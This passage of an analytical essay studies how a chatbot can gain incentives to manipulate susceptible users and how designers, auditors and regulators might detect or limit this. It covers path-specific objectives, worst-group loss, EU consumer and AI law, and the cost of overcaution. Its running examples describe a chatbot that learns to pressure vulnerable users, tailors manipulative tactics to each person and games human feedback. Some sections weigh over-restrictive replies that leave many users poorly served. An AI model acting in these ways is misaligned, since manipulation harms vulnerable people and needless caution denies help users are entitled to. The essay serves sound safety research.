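Here π is the policy for later actions, $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state after the default action, and *G′* is the graph without the arrows that carry the action's influence into *Z*. The action's effects along all other paths still count. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* calls this general approach hiding an incentive, because the system optimizes its reward in a deliberately inaccurate causal model. Leaving out these arrows would mislead an analyst, but it is useful here because it stops training from rewarding influence through *Z*.

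Suppose the delicate state is the user's state of mind and the default is an honest reply. Pressuring a susceptible user then earns 0.50 instead of 0.90, and an honest reply also earns 0.50. The chatbot has no incentive to choose one over the other, because all the reward in this example depends on how the reply affects the user's state of mind. A real objective would need another source of reward, such as the accuracy of the advice, to favour good replies.

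The designer's choice of which node to mark as delicate matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, with a person blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short path. Similarly, if only the user's later type is marked as delicate, the chatbot will not make anyone susceptible but will still take advantage of people who already are. To prevent both, the designer also has to protect the user's current state of mind.

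The designer also has to decide how the delicate state would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways: simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts, use a rule for how the state usually changes, or assume that it stays the same. Each removes the control incentive, even if the estimate is inaccurate, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. But each can still suit some human types badly. For example, assuming no change may be reasonable for a contented user over an afternoon, but not for someone entering a manic episode.

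The agent can still change the delicate state as a side effect, so the method relies on that state being stable. In the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and they did not make recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, partly because control incentives exclude side effects like these.

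Stability may also hold for most types and fail for one. Suppose ordinary, honest replies badly upset 1 in 1,000 typical users and 1 in 5 susceptible ones. Overall, they would upset about 1 user in 200, which a designer might accept as stable. But the chatbot would still harm a fifth of the susceptible users, even with no incentive to harm them. Stability, like incentives, therefore needs to be tested within each type.

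Estimating a path-specific objective from experiments is harder still. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can identify these effects for a single time step but generally not beyond it. Suppose a chatbot sends a pressuring reply and the user writes back. The user's message affects how useful the next reply can be, which the objective should count, but it also affects the user's later state of mind, which the objective should hold at its default. The usefulness of the next reply therefore has to be calculated from the message that followed the pressuring reply, and the state of mind from the message that would have followed an honest reply, but no real user sends both messages.

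A simulation can produce both messages, but only by assuming how the user would have reacted, and researchers know least about how the people most at risk react. If the assumption is wrong, the chatbot could learn to give replies that suit a state of mind the user is not in, though it would not regain the incentive to control the user's state of mind.

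## Reducing the number of types

An analyst who describes users by ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether they live alone or have a memory problem, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible types. Twenty traits give 1,048,576. A computer can easily handle that many types, but measuring how each one responds requires many users. Estimating one approval rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 users, so testing two replies on each of 1,024 types would take about 800,000 people. With twenty traits it would take about 800 million, and some types would be too rare to find 400 users.

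States that change during a conversation multiply these numbers again. If a user can be calm or distressed at each of ten replies, there are 1,024 possible sequences, so 1,024 fixed types become more than a million combinations of type and history. If only the current state matters, the analyst can ignore the histories, but still has to estimate, for each type, how likely each reply is to upset a calm user or calm a distressed one. With two possible replies to choose from, that makes 4,096 probabilities.

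The analyst therefore has to merge types, and every way of merging them can hide a route of influence or invent one.

### One graph for everybody

The five-node diagram of the chatbot already merges types for one arrow, because it includes the arrow from reply to state of mind if that arrow exists for even one type. A combined diagram applies this rule to every arrow. To build one, the analyst checks whether either node in each pair affects the other for any type. With five nodes, there are only ten pairs to check, however many types there are.

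The analyst then needs to run the path test of Everitt and colleagues only once. The combined diagram contains every type's arrows, so if it has no path from the decision through a variable to the utility, no single type's diagram has one. A negative result therefore applies even to types too rare to study.

Merging the arrows can create a loop, which causal influence diagrams do not allow. For example, lack of sleep might lower one person's mood, while low mood makes another person sleep less. Using separate nodes for tonight's sleep and tomorrow's mood removes the loop but makes the graph larger.

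A positive result may be a false alarm, because one type can supply the first arrow of a path and another type the second. Suppose a chatbot plays a character in a game and earns reward when players buy things. Half of the players are children and half are adults. The character can send a message announcing that it is ill. (All the figures here are hypothetical.)

| Player | Upset without the message | Upset with the message | Buys if calm | Buys if upset |
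|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 20% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Adult | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

The message upsets children, who can't pay. Being upset makes adults buy, but the message doesn't upset them. With or without the message, children buy nothing and 18% of adults buy something, so the chatbot gains nothing from sending it. The combined diagram still contains the whole path from message to distress to purchase.

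An analyst who averaged the strength of each arrow would even put a number on this imaginary route. The message raises the chance of being upset by 25 percentage points on average, and being upset raises the chance of buying by 20 points on average. Multiplying the two gives five extra purchases per hundred messages. If *a*(*t*) is the effect of the message on a player of type *t*, and *b*(*t*) is the effect of being upset on that player's purchases, the correct average is

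$$\mathbb{E}[a\,b]=\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b]+\operatorname{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance term measures whether the same people have both arrows. In this example it is −0.05, which cancels the 0.05 from the averages. If the message upset only adults instead, the covariance would be +0.05 and the real gain would be 0.10, twice the gain calculated from the averages.

To check an alarm, the analyst lists who has each arrow and looks carefully for anyone who has both. For example, a child playing on a tablet with a parent's saved payment card might buy as readily as an adult, in which case the message would raise that child's chance of buying by 20 points. Likewise, if one arrow exists for everyone who lives alone and another for everyone with a memory problem, 256 of the 1,024 types have both.

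A more serious limitation is that almost every arrow between two human reactions exists for somebody. With enough types, the combined diagram will flag nearly everything in the user's mind. It is most useful for arrows that the designers control. For example, in the redesigned recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks, no type has an arrow from changed opinions to the reward, and one graph is enough to show this.

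### Grouping by response

Another way to reduce the number of types is to put together all those for whom the same action earns the most reward. With *m* possible actions there are at most *m* groups. The chatbot has two possible replies, so its 1,024 types, or its million, form at most two groups. If it can tell which group a user is in, merging the types doesn't change the best reward it can get:

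$$\sum_t q(t)\max_d p(d,t)=\sum_d Q_d\,\bar p_d,$$

where *Q*_d is the share of users for whom reply *d* is best, and $\bar p_d$ is their average approval of it. Averaging does no harm here because everyone in a group receives the same reply.

Grouping types this way simplifies the analysis but doesn't reduce the measurement, because the analyst needs to know how each type responds before assigning it to a group. For 1,024 types and two replies, that still means measuring 2,048 approval rates. A real chatbot can also write an enormous number of different replies, so the analyst has to sort them into a few kinds, such as honest, flattering and pressuring. This averages over replies instead of people.

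Grouping by the best reply also discards the size of each effect, which matters when signals are noisy. Suppose the susceptible 2% consist of two equally common types. Mildly susceptible users approve of honest replies with probability 0.70 and pressuring replies with probability 0.80. For highly susceptible users, the probabilities are 0.30 and 1.00. The averages across the two types are 0.50 and 0.90, as before. Pressure is the best reply for both types, so they belong in the same group.

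Now suppose the chatbot sees only a cue, which appears in 1% of typical users and in half the users of just one susceptible type. The table shows the gain per reply from pressuring users who show the cue, averaged over all users.

| Susceptible users who show the cue | Gain predicted after merging | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the highly susceptible | 0.00004 | 0.00154 |
| Half of the mildly susceptible | 0.00004 | −0.00146 |

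After merging highly and mildly susceptible users into one type, the analyst knows only that a quarter of susceptible users show the cue, and predicts a negligible gain whichever group the cue marks. The actual gain is almost forty times the predicted one if the cue marks highly susceptible users. If it marks mildly susceptible users, pressure lowers approval, and the chatbot does better by ignoring the cue.

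For a single reply, merging two types is safe if pressure changes approval by the same amount in both, or if both show the same signals equally often, so that the system cannot tell them apart. An analyst could apply the first condition by rounding each type's gain from pressure to the nearest 0.05, which allows at most 41 groups. But with five kinds of reply instead of two, the same rounding allows almost 900,000 groups.

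Repeated decisions cause a similar problem. Honesty is the best single reply for every typical user, but pressure might have a 20% chance of making some of them permanently susceptible and a 5% chance for the others. By the same calculation as before, pressuring the more changeable users is worthwhile if more than 10 replies follow, compared with more than 40 for the others. In a conversation of 20 replies, the chatbot would therefore begin by pressuring only the more changeable users, but grouping users by the best single reply puts all typical users in one type. Grouping them by the best sequence of replies would avoid this mistake, but there are more than a million sequences of 20 replies.

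### A single susceptibility score

A susceptibility score replaces a user's type with one number, say from 0 to 10. The analyst gives each trait a weight, adds up the weights of the user's traits, and estimates how users' responses to each kind of reply change with the score. Estimating ten weights and a few response curves requires far less data than estimating thousands of separate approval rates.

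The score assumes that one ranking of users is right for every manipulative tactic. If Δ_d(*t*) is the extra approval that tactic *d* earns from type *t* compared with an honest reply, then for every tactic and every two types,

$$s(t)\ge s(t')\ \Longrightarrow\ \Delta_d(t)\ge\Delta_d(t').$$

Two users with the same score must therefore respond equally to each tactic. This assumption fails when people are susceptible to different tactics. For example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder might welcome endless reassurance and find lavish praise off-putting, while a manic user has the opposite reaction. Their approval rates might be as follows.

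| User | Honest reply | Reassurance | Lavish praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mania | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Averaged over the two tactics, manipulation gains 0.10 from each user, so a score based on average gain would rank both users equally. A designer who relied on this score might set a penalty of 0.15 for every manipulative reply, enough to cancel the average gain. A chatbot that matched the tactic to the user would still gain 0.25 after the penalty, down from 0.40. Changing the score's weights cannot fix this, because the user with obsessive-compulsive disorder has to rank higher for reassurance and the manic user higher for praise.

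Some evidence suggests that real profiles differ in this way. In the SIM-VAIL tests, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the effect of a simulated user's vulnerability on the chatbots' behaviour depended strongly on what the user wanted. However, they measured the chatbots' replies, not the users' susceptibility.

A separate score for each tactic would solve the problem but bring back the large number of types. Three scores from 0 to 10 have 1,331 possible combinations, more than the original 1,024 types. Rating each user as high or low on three tactics gives only eight types. A single score is reasonable when the analysis concerns one tactic, such as making users feel guilty for leaving.

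### Named groups in European law

Legislators can't measure how every type of person responds, so they name a few groups in advance. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) starts from the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort this consumer's decisions about a product. When a trader aims a practice at a particular group, courts consider its likely effect on the average member of that group.

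Courts also use the average member of a group when a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of "a clearly identifiable group" whose infirmity, age or credulity makes them particularly vulnerable to it. The trader must have been able to foresee this.

Averaging within the vulnerable group can repeat the original mistake, depending on how a court defines the group. In one version of the chatbot example, pressure works on only 5% of users over 65. If the group is everyone over 65, its average member resists and the practice looks acceptable, but if the group is only those older people whom age makes vulnerable to pressure, its average member gives in. The directive's wording fits the narrower group better, because it refers to people who are vulnerable to the practice in question. But the group must also be clearly identifiable, and a court may struggle to identify people who have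 nothing in common except how they respond, even if a chatbot has learned to recognize them from their messages.

The directive also states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", and leaves judges to decide what reaction is typical. A judge therefore doesn't have to calculate a mean. But 95% of the people over 65 in this example resist, so resisting is still the typical reaction in that group.

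Another provision deals more directly with a person's current state. When courts decide whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement could qualify. The text does not specify whether a company counts as aware of a death that a customer has mentioned only to its chatbot.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" if this substantially distorts someone's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. If each of the three categories is a yes-or-no question, there are only eight types of user, and a company can know in advance which people they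 cover.

People outside the list get less protection. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude loneliness because anybody may experience it. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a social or economic situation. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, but a first manic episode might not be long-term.

Exploiting loneliness could still violate the Act's separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques. That ban is harder to apply because the technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban on exploiting listed vulnerabilities has no such condition, because these people are considered already less able to protect themselves. Both bans cover systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns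 manipulation by gaming human feedback.

The guidelines also partly address the problem with averages. Authorities should normally ask how a technique would affect the average individual in the targeted group. But when manipulation is highly personalised, or harms specific vulnerable groups, they may consider particular individuals instead. So an authority could act on what a chatbot did to one susceptible user if it could show that this had caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

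On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal keeps the directive's core principles and adds safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes one of them, a ban on personalised prices based on profiling that could harm minors or vulnerable consumers. Such a rule restricts what a company does with a type signal, so it depends less on how the average member of a group would react, though somebody still has to decide who is vulnerable. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to discuss the proposal.

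Any list of groups will omit someone. Some methods avoid this by looking for the worst-affected share of users without defining groups in advance.

### When the average is almost enough

Economists have found a case in which one average can replace a whole distribution of people with little loss. In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith modelled an economy in which households cannot fully insure against random changes in their earnings and so end up with unequal wealth. In principle, forecasting such an economy requires knowing how much wealth every household has. But as Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues (2017) describe in *When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality*, Krusell and Smith found that average wealth was nearly sufficient, and that total output, consumption and investment behaved almost exactly as they would with a single representative household.

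The result depends on several conditions. Most households in the model save nearly the same share of an extra dollar, so it hardly matters who receives it. The poorest households behave differently, but they own too little to affect the total much. Everyone faces the same interest rate and wage for a given amount of skill. The result also applies only to totals, not to individual households. The economist Robert Lucas, whom Ahn and colleagues quote, wrote that for "individual behavior and welfare, of course, heterogeneity is everything."

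In the chatbot example, susceptible users are still too rare to affect the total much, but the other conditions fail. Users respond to pressure in opposite ways, and the chatbot can choose a different reply for each of them, whereas no one in Krusell and Smith's economy sets a separate interest rate for each household.

Once a system can target individuals, averages no longer determine what it will do. A second population in which every user approves of honest replies with probability 0.794 and pressuring ones with probability 0.606 would have the same averages as the original. A chatbot that could identify each user's type would pressure every susceptible user in the original population but nobody in the second.

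Even for totals, the economic result is less general than its reputation suggests. Ahn and colleagues built a model in which some households hold all their wealth in assets that are costly to sell, such as a house, and spend whatever they earn. These households cannot quickly spend more when they expect higher incomes in future. With a realistic number of them, average wealth is no longer enough to predict the totals, and total consumption responds to economic shocks differently than a representative household's would. Krusell and Smith themselves found that results departed markedly from the standard single-household prediction when they let households differ in their preferences.

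Their procedure is still worth copying. They guessed which summary of the distribution would be enough, solved the model with it, and then checked how far off its forecasts were. An analyst who has merged types can likewise measure the responses of some of the original types and compare them with the model's predictions. But the error in the overall average is the wrong measure here, because in the chatbot example it would be only 1% even if the model had missed the pressure on every susceptible user.

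## The worst-affected group of a given size

An analyst who cannot list every vulnerable group can choose a minimum group size instead. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider every group that makes up at least a chosen share α of the population, and calculate the average loss in the group where it is highest. If that average is acceptable, so is the average in every other group of that size or larger, including groups the analyst has not identified. They developed the method to test prediction models, where the loss is the size of an error, but for a chatbot the loss can be harm to the user.

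### Finding the worst group

Let *Z* stand for the traits and circumstances the analyst has recorded about each user, and let $P_Z$ be their distribution among all users. A distribution $Q_Z$ counts as a group if no set of traits *A* is more than 1/α times as common in it as among all users:

$$\mathcal Q_\alpha=\Big\{Q_Z : Q_Z(A)\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,P_Z(A)\ \text{for every } A\Big\}.$$

In a group that makes up a tenth of users, for example, widowed people can be at most ten times as common as among all users.

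Widowed users over 70 who write at night are such a group if there are enough of them, and so is any other combination of recorded traits. If μ(*Z*) is the expected harm to a user with traits *Z*, the worst-group loss is

$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q_Z\in\mathcal Q_\alpha}\mathbb E_{Z\sim Q_Z}[\mu(Z)].$$

Nobody has to search through all these groups. To build the worst one, the analyst ranks users by expected harm and takes them from the top until they make up a share α. Adding anyone else could only lower the average or leave it unchanged. The worst-group loss is therefore the average of the worst α tail, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk:

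$$W_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mu_{(t)}\,dt,$$

where $\mu_{(t)}$ is the expected harm to the user who is a share *t* of the way down the ranking.

Suppose the chatbot in the running example has learned to pressure susceptible users and be honest with the rest. The harm is 1 for each user it pressures and 0 for everyone else. If *Z* reveals who is susceptible, the worst-group loss is 0.02/α for any α of at least 2%.

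| Smallest group considered (α) | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 100% (the average over all users) | 0.02 |

The analyst can also decide how much harm is acceptable and find the smallest group size at which the worst-group loss stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. If the limit is 0.25, then 0.02/α must be at most 0.25, so the guarantee covers only groups of 8% or more, and the susceptible users are too few to be covered.

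### Estimating the loss

The analyst observes what happened to each user but not the expected harm to users like them. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the worst-group loss in two stages. They first train a model on one part of the data to predict harm from *Z*. They then apply the model to the other users, rank them by predicted harm and average the worst α.

Errors in the predictions would bias this average, so they correct it by adding the average of actual minus predicted harm among the users ranked worst. If predicted harm averages 0.18 for the worst 10% and their actual harm averages 0.20, the correction adds 0.02. They repeat the process with the parts of the data in different roles and average the results.

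This avoids having to measure every type separately. The analyst wants only one number, the average harm in the tail, and every user's data help to train the same prediction model. If that model predicts well for users it has not seen, the estimate will be good even if no two users share the same traits. For harms with a fixed maximum, Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$|\text{error}|\le\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(e_{\text{fit}}+e_{\text{best}}+\frac{C}{n^{1/4}}\right).$$

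The first term, $e_{\text{fit}}$, depends on how much worse the trained model predicts than the best model of its kind. The second, $e_{\text{best}}$, depends on how far that best model is from the truth. The third term shrinks as the number of users, *n*, grows. The number of traits does not appear, but extra traits can still increase the error if they make harm harder to predict. Small groups are difficult because the factor 2/α makes the same prediction error count five times as much for a group that is 2% of users as for one that is 10%.

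Li and colleagues tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average. They also compared four models that classify satellite images. One had the lowest average loss, but another did better on the worst groups. On images taken several years later, the model that did better on the worst groups was right 56% of the time, and the others were right 51% to 53% of the time. Both tests show that a good average can hide a badly served group that no one defined in advance, though neither test involved influence on people.

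### How the route can disappear again

The method finds the worst group only among groups that can be defined using *Z*. If *Z* contains nothing related to susceptibility, the expected harm is 0.02 for every user, so the worst-group loss equals the average at every α.

A partial clue can be almost as misleading. Suppose *Z* includes a proxy, such as mentioning loneliness, that flags 10% of users, and 15% of those are susceptible. The estimated worst-group loss at 10% is then 0.15, while the true figure is 0.20. At 2% the estimate is still 0.15, although the true figure is 1, because the analyst cannot tell flagged users apart. With a limit of 0.25, the chatbot would pass at every group size while pressuring every susceptible user.

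Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves that this error always goes in the same direction. He studies how a change, such as a new version of a product, affects each individual. The worst-α average over groups defined by recorded traits can understate the harm to the worst-affected α of individuals, but never overstate it. The gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\text{standard deviation of individual effects among people with the same } Z\big].$$

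In the proxy example, this formula allows a gap of up to 0.51 at α = 10%, while the real gap is 0.05. The formula is a loose check, but a bad result is still informative. In a case study of French job-search counselling, Kallus found that a hypothetical change with a small average benefit would harm a substantial group. Policymakers can identify the people in that group from recorded traits.

If harm can't be negative, a simpler check is that the worst-group loss cannot exceed the average harm divided by α, because that would require more harm than there is in the whole population. In the proxy example, this puts the true figure for the worst-affected 10% between 0.15 and 0.20. The check fails if benefits to some users offset harm to others in the average. The bounds on the share harmed can then help if outcomes are either good or bad, because *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that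 the worst-α average depends only on that share and the average effect.

Ranking users by the harm they actually suffered, without using *Z*, can make random harm look like targeting. Suppose a fault makes the chatbot pressure a random 2% of users. The worst 10% by actual harm would again average 0.20, although the chatbot targets nobody. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) warn in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that this approach is often too conservative, because the "group" it protects may be a product of random noise.

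A reasonable compromise is to put into *Z* everything the chatbot observes before it replies. *Z* then contains anything the chatbot could use to choose whom to pressure. Li and colleagues allow *Z* to include text, which makes this feasible for conversations. This *Z* would not identify everyone who reacts badly to a reply that all users receive, because some of them may give no sign beforehand.

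### From testing a system to limiting its incentives

Li and colleagues' method evaluates a fixed system. In the running example, a chatbot that is honest with everyone has a worst-group loss of zero, but that doesn't show whether pressuring users would increase its reward. To study that incentive, the analyst first has to optimize the policy for its reward, using the same information the real system will have, and then calculate the worst-group loss. If an update gives the system a memory, the analyst has to repeat both steps.

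Designers can instead make the worst-group loss a constraint in training:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[U]\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_\alpha(\pi)\le c.$$

The choice of α determines whether this constraint has any effect. With α at 10% and *c* at 0.25, the constraint allows the targeted policy, because the policy's worst-group loss is 0.20. With α at 2% and the same *c*, the chatbot could pressure each susceptible user at most a quarter of the time.

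Another option is to subtract λ times the worst-group loss from the reward. Pressuring all the susceptible users raises the chatbot's reward by 0.008 per reply and the worst-group loss at 2% from zero to 1, so any λ above 0.008 removes the incentive. A penalty on average harm would need a λ above 0.40, because the average rises by only 0.02. Both calculations assume that *Z* identifies the susceptible users.

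Some methods for training language models already limit rare, severe harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, point out that the usual constraint on expected harm does not guarantee this. Their method compares a model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model and rewards improvements across it. Designers can choose to give the worst scores extra weight. Their models were less harmful than models trained with the usual constraint, and about as helpful.

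However, these scores are given to replies rather than people, so the distribution stays the same if a new model harms one user instead of another. Kallus notes in *Treatment Effect Risk* that a change can harm some individuals even if it improves outcomes at every point in the distribution.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to improve its worst responses to each prompt, then average the results over prompts. That could prevent an occasional terrible reply to an ordinary question. But if only a few vulnerable users write a certain kind of prompt, the average gives those prompts little weight, even when every response to them is harmful.

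Training a model directly to do better on the worst group is harder than measuring how it does on that group. In Duchi and colleagues' method, the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly with added data as the number of traits grows. In one version, halving it takes four times as much data with one trait but 2,048 times as much with ten. Duchi and colleagues got much better results in practice and suspect that the guarantee is too pessimistic. Li and colleagues note that each training step involves a problem whose number of variables is the square of the number of examples, so 10,000 conversations would mean 100 million variables.

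Large neural networks pose another problem because they can memorize their training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained models to recognize hair colour in celebrity photographs, few of which showed blond men. They compared ordinary training with worst-group training, which minimizes error on whichever of several predefined groups the model does worst on. Both methods fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so worst-group training had almost no errors left to correct. On new photographs, both models were right only 41% of the time in the worst group. When the researchers stopped training early, before the models had memorized the photographs, accuracy in that group was 88% with worst-group training and 25% with ordinary training. Worst-group training with early stopping lowered average accuracy from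 about 95% to 92%.

Finally, a few mislabelled or unusual examples can dominate the worst case. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier remedy that discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. In the chatbot example, discarding the worst 2% would remove exactly the susceptible users. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) does nearly the opposite, sampling bad outputs more often so that training has more chances to correct rare failures. Someone has to read the worst conversations and check whether the harm is real to decide which approach suits a given case.

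### Caution that everyone pays for

A system that guards against the worst case may become overcautious with everyone. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he acknowledged that this had made it less useful to many users without these problems.

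In the chatbot example, suppose as before that honest advice badly upsets 1 in 5 susceptible users and 1 in 1,000 others, and now count each upset as a harm of 1. A guarded reply that only recommends seeing a professional upsets nobody, but it is unhelpful, so it counts as a harm of 0.05 to each user who receives it.

| Policy | Worst-group loss at 2% | Worst-group loss at 10% | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
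| Honest advice for everyone | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Guarded replies for everyone | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Guarded replies only for susceptible users | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, minimizing the loss for the worst-affected 2% of users leads it to give everyone guarded replies, which makes the average harm ten times as high. For the worst-affected 10%, honest advice is slightly better. If the designer had left unhelpfulness out of the measure of harm, guarded replies would have been better at every group size α.

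Designers can limit this drawback in several ways. They can set a ceiling on the worst-group loss instead of minimizing it, and a ceiling of 0.25 would permit honest advice here. They can also minimize a weighted average of the worst-group loss and the average harm, a special case of a measure that Li and colleagues propose. At α = 2%, honest advice then has the lowest weighted average if the worst group gets less than about 23% of the weight.

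The last row of the table shows the benefit of treating people differently. OpenAI moved in this direction when Altman announced looser rules for adults who verify their age. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that these rules would allow erotica. But age is a weak indicator of susceptibility, and a chatbot that can recognize susceptible users to protect them can also exploit them. The worst-group constraint must therefore still apply when a system personalizes its replies.

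The evidence on how much caution reduces performance is mixed. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, small models wrote positive film reviews. A model trained to improve the worst 10% of its responses scored 0.66 on its worst 20%, compared with 0.29 for a model trained on the worst 90%. Over the worst 80% of responses, the more cautious model scored lower (0.79 against 0.89), though scores varied widely between training runs. In two tests of harmful text, the more cautious model did better on both measures, but those tests measured only harm, so a model would not have lost points for being unhelpful.

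### Who chooses α

No calculation can determine how small a group deserves protection. When the group is the whole population (α = 100%), only the average counts, and as α approaches zero, only the worst-off individual does. Li and colleagues connect their method with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours arrangements that do most for the worst-off group, but the principle doesn't specify how small that group may be.

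Li and colleagues suggest starting from a group that people already agree to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%, so a guarantee at 5% covers that group and all others at least as large. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure in other fields. Some follow regulations and others compare several values. Studies of energy systems often use values between 1% and 10%.

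A company that chooses its own α can choose one at which its product passes. If the limit on loss is 0.25, the chatbot in the running example passes when α is 10%, because its loss is 0.20, but fails when α is 5%, because its loss is 0.40. Publishing the worst-group loss at every group size would make such a choice harder to hide and let regulators and users apply their own values. It would not settle who decides what counts as harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address the difference in power between the people who deploy a system and the people subject to it.

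### Groups too small for the guarantee

Groups smaller than α get less protection, and sometimes none. If harm can't be negative, a group half the size of α can suffer at most twice the permitted average harm. A limit of 0.25 on the average harm to groups of 8% therefore implies a limit of 0.50 for groups of 4%. For groups of 2%, the limit is 1, which permits any amount of harm.

Some of the people most at risk belong to much smaller groups, such as the 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample would need about 570,000 users to include 400 of these people, compared with 4,000 users for a group that makes up 10% of users. An auditor who sampled messages instead of users would come across them even less often, since *About Chatbot Psychosis* by Raicu quotes OpenAI's estimate that these signs appear in 0.01% of messages.

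An auditor could narrow the population before looking for the worst-affected group. If all of these users were among the 2% with the longest conversations, they would make up 3.5% of that smaller population. The auditor could then study them with a sample of about 11,000, but would learn nothing about people outside that 2%.

Another approach is to test the rarest and most serious cases by name, although any list will miss some. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) offers guarantees for groups chosen in advance, even if they overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with the company's rules rose from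 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, and from 50% to 97% on those related to emotional dependence. These tests measured replies, not what happened to users, but they covered people whom a guarantee for the worst-affected 5% or 10% would have missed.
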